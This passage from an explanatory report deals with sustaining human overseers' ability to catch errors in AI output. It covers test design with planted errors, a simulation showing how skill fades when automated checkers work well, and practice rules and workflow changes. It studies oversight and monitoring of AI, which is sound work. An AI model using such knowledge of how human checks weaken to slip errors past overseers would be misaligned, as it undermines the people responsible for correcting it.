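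An overseer who rejects 5% of good work makes only about five false alarms in 100 clean cases, too few to estimate the rate precisely. Adding clean cases therefore helps more than adding cases with errors. With 400 clean cases, the standard error falls to 0.16. But 500 cases at five minutes each would take one overseer nearly 42 hours, compared with about 17 hours for 200 cases. An expert would also have to verify the cases beforehand, which would take about 67 hours for 200 cases at 20 minutes each, although the employer can reuse them for new staff if nobody shares the answers.

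Estimating a team's performance takes less time per person than estimating each overseer's individually. If ten overseers each did 20 wrong and 20 clean cases, each would spend just over three hours, and the team estimate would have a standard error of roughly 0.17. It wouldn't identify the weakest checker, but it could show whether the team is anywhere near the target.

### How a test can mislead

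Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. The raters of teaching videos caught the largest planted errors nearly twice as often as the smallest, so choosing different errors could have changed the result substantially. An employer who plants only absurd figures will get scores that are too high. It is safer to copy errors that reviewers have found in the system's past output, including those missed at first. Even then, a test measures detection only of the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. For AI-written research, Gan and Gan suggest planting inappropriate statistical tests, reversed signs, and leaks of test data into training data, but an overseer who finds all three could still miss an invented citation.

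Errors are also much more common in a test than in most jobs, and in the search experiments rarity raised people's threshold by 1.80 standard deviations. Consider an overseer who catches 90% of errors with 5% false alarms in a test where half of the cases are wrong. If her threshold rose by that much at work, she would catch only about 30% of errors, even with the same d'. The shift may well be smaller when reading documents than when searching images, but a hit rate from a test is not a safe estimate of the hit rate on the job.

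An employer can measure the hit rate on the job by planting a few errors in the ordinary workload. This is slow, because if planted errors make up 2% of the work, an overseer has to review 5,000 outputs to see 100 of them. The employer will therefore usually have to combine results across a team. It also needs a reliable way to remove every planted error that an overseer accepts, before a manager acts on it.

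The answer key can also be wrong. Two clinicians who looked for omissions in the same hospital summaries agreed on only about half of them. If an expert misses a fault in a briefing and an overseer finds it, the test will count it as a false alarm. Someone independent should therefore review disputed cases before the employer calculates scores. If there are many disputes, the error class probably needs a better definition.

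A test of unaided checking should also resemble the conditions in which overseers would have to work unaided. An automated checker may stop being useful because the work has changed, and overseers would then have to check unfamiliar cases without it. A test on last year's routine cases would overestimate how well they would do.

### Better checkers, weaker reserves

Gan and Gan also modelled mathematically how an organisation decides how much checking practice to pay for. The organisation has an automated checker that sometimes fails, and checking skill fades without practice. It minimises the combined cost of practice, training and undetected errors. The table shows three versions of the organisation after its checker has worked for a long time without interruption, all with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The results come from a simulation with assumed costs and rates of forgetting, and nobody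 has measured them in a workplace.

| Quality of the automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | Caught 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Highest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the model, the organisation with the best checker does best on ordinary days and worst when the checker fails. Because the checker already catches nearly everything, an hour of staff practice prevents very few extra errors on ordinary days, so the organisation stops paying for it. It chooses to let most of the skill fade, even though it expects the loss and bears the full cost of every missed error.

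On average, that choice reduces missed errors. Over a long run of working and failed periods, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. During failures alone, however, it misses more, at 41.3% compared with 23.0%. Whether this is acceptable depends on the consequences of a failure. The averages assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. A software update that disabled the checker and introduced new errors at the same time would make the weak reserve much more harmful.

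An employer can instead set a minimum skill level, such as requiring that overseers always be able to catch at least 50% of errors without the checker. In the model, this requirement adds nothing to the total cost with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best one. The best checker still has the lowest total cost (0.81 per period, compared with 1.20 and 1.84), so in the model an employer does better to buy it and spend part of the savings on practice than to buy a weaker checker to maintain people's skills.

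Organisations have less reason to maintain checking skill when they don't bear the full harm from their mistakes. In the version with the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps so little skill that it catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, down from 50%.

The result depends on the checker being a substitute for human skill. Some tools instead make expertise more valuable, for instance by finding evidence that only an expert can interpret, and Gan and Gan acknowledge that the result could then disappear. The Polish colonoscopy findings fit the model's prediction but have too many other possible explanations to confirm it. A large employer could produce better evidence with the design Gan and Gan recommend, which introduces a new tool to teams in random order and tests every team without the tool before and after its introduction.

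### Why retraining can come too late

Some employers may plan to retrain people if the checker ever fails. But training takes time to work, and skill keeps fading in the meantime. In an arithmetic example from Gan and Gan, a team needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure. A team that starts at exactly 1 has enough for the first decision, then falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729. To have enough for all four decisions, it has to start at:

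1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

Under the same assumptions as the model, a team that must still catch 50% of errors in the last period before help arrives has to be able to catch about 60% at the start. For a 90% target, it has to start at about 96%. The loss rate and the delay are made up, so an employer would have to estimate its own loss rate from repeated tests and its own delay from how long trainees take to become competent.

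The reserve can be smaller if qualified people are already due to finish their training, or if unaided checking during the failure keeps skills up. An employer also needs less of a reserve when a checker is unavailable for a fifth of the time in short bursts than when it is unavailable for the same total time in long stretches, so the employer can't work out how much skill to keep from a supplier's average uptime alone.

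### Rules that require recent practice

Two other industries have long required their staff to keep practising. According to Gan and Gan, a US airline pilot may not fly passengers in a type of aircraft without having made at least three take-offs and landings in it within the previous 90 days. A US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the controls. Operators also take an annual operating test and practise specified emergencies every year, on a simulator where necessary.

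These rules guarantee practice, but the amounts are not tied to any measured level of skill. If a similar rule for AI overseers counted only hours, an overseer could meet it by spending 56 hours a quarter approving output without working out a single answer. Gan and Gan suggest keeping the structure but requiring overseers to do a minimum amount of *unaided* checking, take a regular unaided test, and work under supervision for a while if they fall below the minimum. The minimum would depend on how many errors the employer needs them to catch.

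An employer also has to record how often overseers practice. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automation doesn't reinforce manual flying skills. Three years later, a government auditor found that the agency could not determine how often pilots flew by hand.

Unaided work reduces output. If overseers work at half their usual speed without the tool, and do so one day in ten, the employer loses 5% of their capacity. The employer can keep the tool's protection on those days by having overseers check each document alone and commit to a verdict before seeing what the tool found. They can learn from every disagreement if somebody checks the source to find out whether the overseer or the tool was right. Otherwise, they may only learn to agree with the tool.

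Simulation suits errors that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, but Gan and Gan caution that designed exercises may not reproduce the range of cases that people meet in routine work. A team that practises on the same dozen faults every year may learn to catch only those faults.

Airport X-ray systems can train and test screeners by inserting images of fictional weapons into scans of real bags, then showing the screeners whether they spotted them. The same approach could work for AI briefings. An employer would plant errors and reveal each one as soon as the overseer has decided. Overseers would see errors more often and get immediate feedback, much as in the search experiments, where bursts of frequent targets improved detection. Those bursts also increased false alarms, so an employer who counts only the planted errors that people catch could think overseers have become more skilled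 when they are just flagging more briefings.

| Method | What it maintains | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum hours, as for pilots and reactor operators | Familiarity with the work | Scheduling and record-keeping | Hours can pass without any real checking |
| Periods of unaided work | The whole skill, on real cases | Slower output | Needs someone to settle who was right |
| Simulation | Responses to rare failures | Designing the exercises | May not resemble the job |
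| Planted errors in daily work | Alertness to known errors | Verifying cases and removing missed errors | Covers only errors that someone planted |

The table compares the methods by how they work. No trial has compared them for people who check AI output, so which one works best is unknown. Periods of unaided work with feedback probably come closest to what an overseer needs, because the person must judge the evidence and then learns whether that judgement was sound.

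### Changing the task instead of the person

Some failures have little to do with skill. Several technology employees skipped the agent's trace when the answer looked fine, and a course on percentages would not have changed that. In such cases, changing how the work is arranged may help more than training.

An employer can have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment cited by Gan and Gan, concluded that features designed to make people think first can reduce over-reliance. But the teaching-video raters, who scored each video first, rarely changed their ratings even when the AI's score was sound, so they missed most of the help it could have offered. And in the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, having people and AI judge separately lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. Deciding first is therefore worth testing in each workplace before it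 becomes a rule. It also doubles the work for long documents, because an overseer would have to write her own briefing before reading the AI's, which she would then no longer need.

Smaller changes can slow overseers down without asking them for a full answer. A screen could highlight doubtful words or require the overseer to paste in the passage that supports a claim. In the experiment with logic problems and estimates, highlighting generally didn't improve people's judgement of the advice. Requiring the passage seems more promising for citations because overseers would have to open the source, though this is untested. The researchers who tested trained doctors in Pakistan have also run a randomised trial of behavioural nudges. It would be most useful to employers if it reports how the nudges affect doctors' use of good advice as well as bad.

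Friction is inexpensive to introduce, but the time adds up. An extra 30 seconds on each of 10,000 outputs is about 83 hours of work. An employer could reserve friction for the claims that affect a decision.

A smaller workload can reduce rushed checking, and Gaube and colleagues count available time among the conditions for effective oversight. But time isn't sufficient, since the freelancers who spent 20 minutes on each answer did no better than if they had accepted everything. An employer who hires more people to read AI output could also overload the few experts who settle the doubtful cases. Something similar happened at ICLR, a large AI research conference, where submissions rose by almost 60% between 2024 and 2025. According to Gan and Gan, the number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh up the reviews and help reach decisions, grew by only 32%, so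 each area chair's load rose from 11.6 submissions to 14.1.

Someone should also compare errors across outputs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system. If overseers keep finding that AI briefings omit the same limitation, fixing the instructions that produce the briefings is usually better than relying on people to catch the omission every time.

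Authority to stop the work can make up for some missing skill. While its checker is down, the model organisation with the middle checker catches 50.0% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 78.9% if it accepts a rate of 20%. At the extreme, an organisation that can safely hold back every output until the checker returns may need hardly any reserve of human skill, as Gan and Gan acknowledge. This isn't an option for a hospital that needs a scan read tonight.

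That authority has to work in practice. Gaube and colleagues warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. An employer can find out whether it has done this by running a drill on a busy day in which the automated checker fails and some of the output is wrong. The employer should record how many errors the overseers caught, whether anyone held back work they couldn't check, and how long a manager took to accept the delay.
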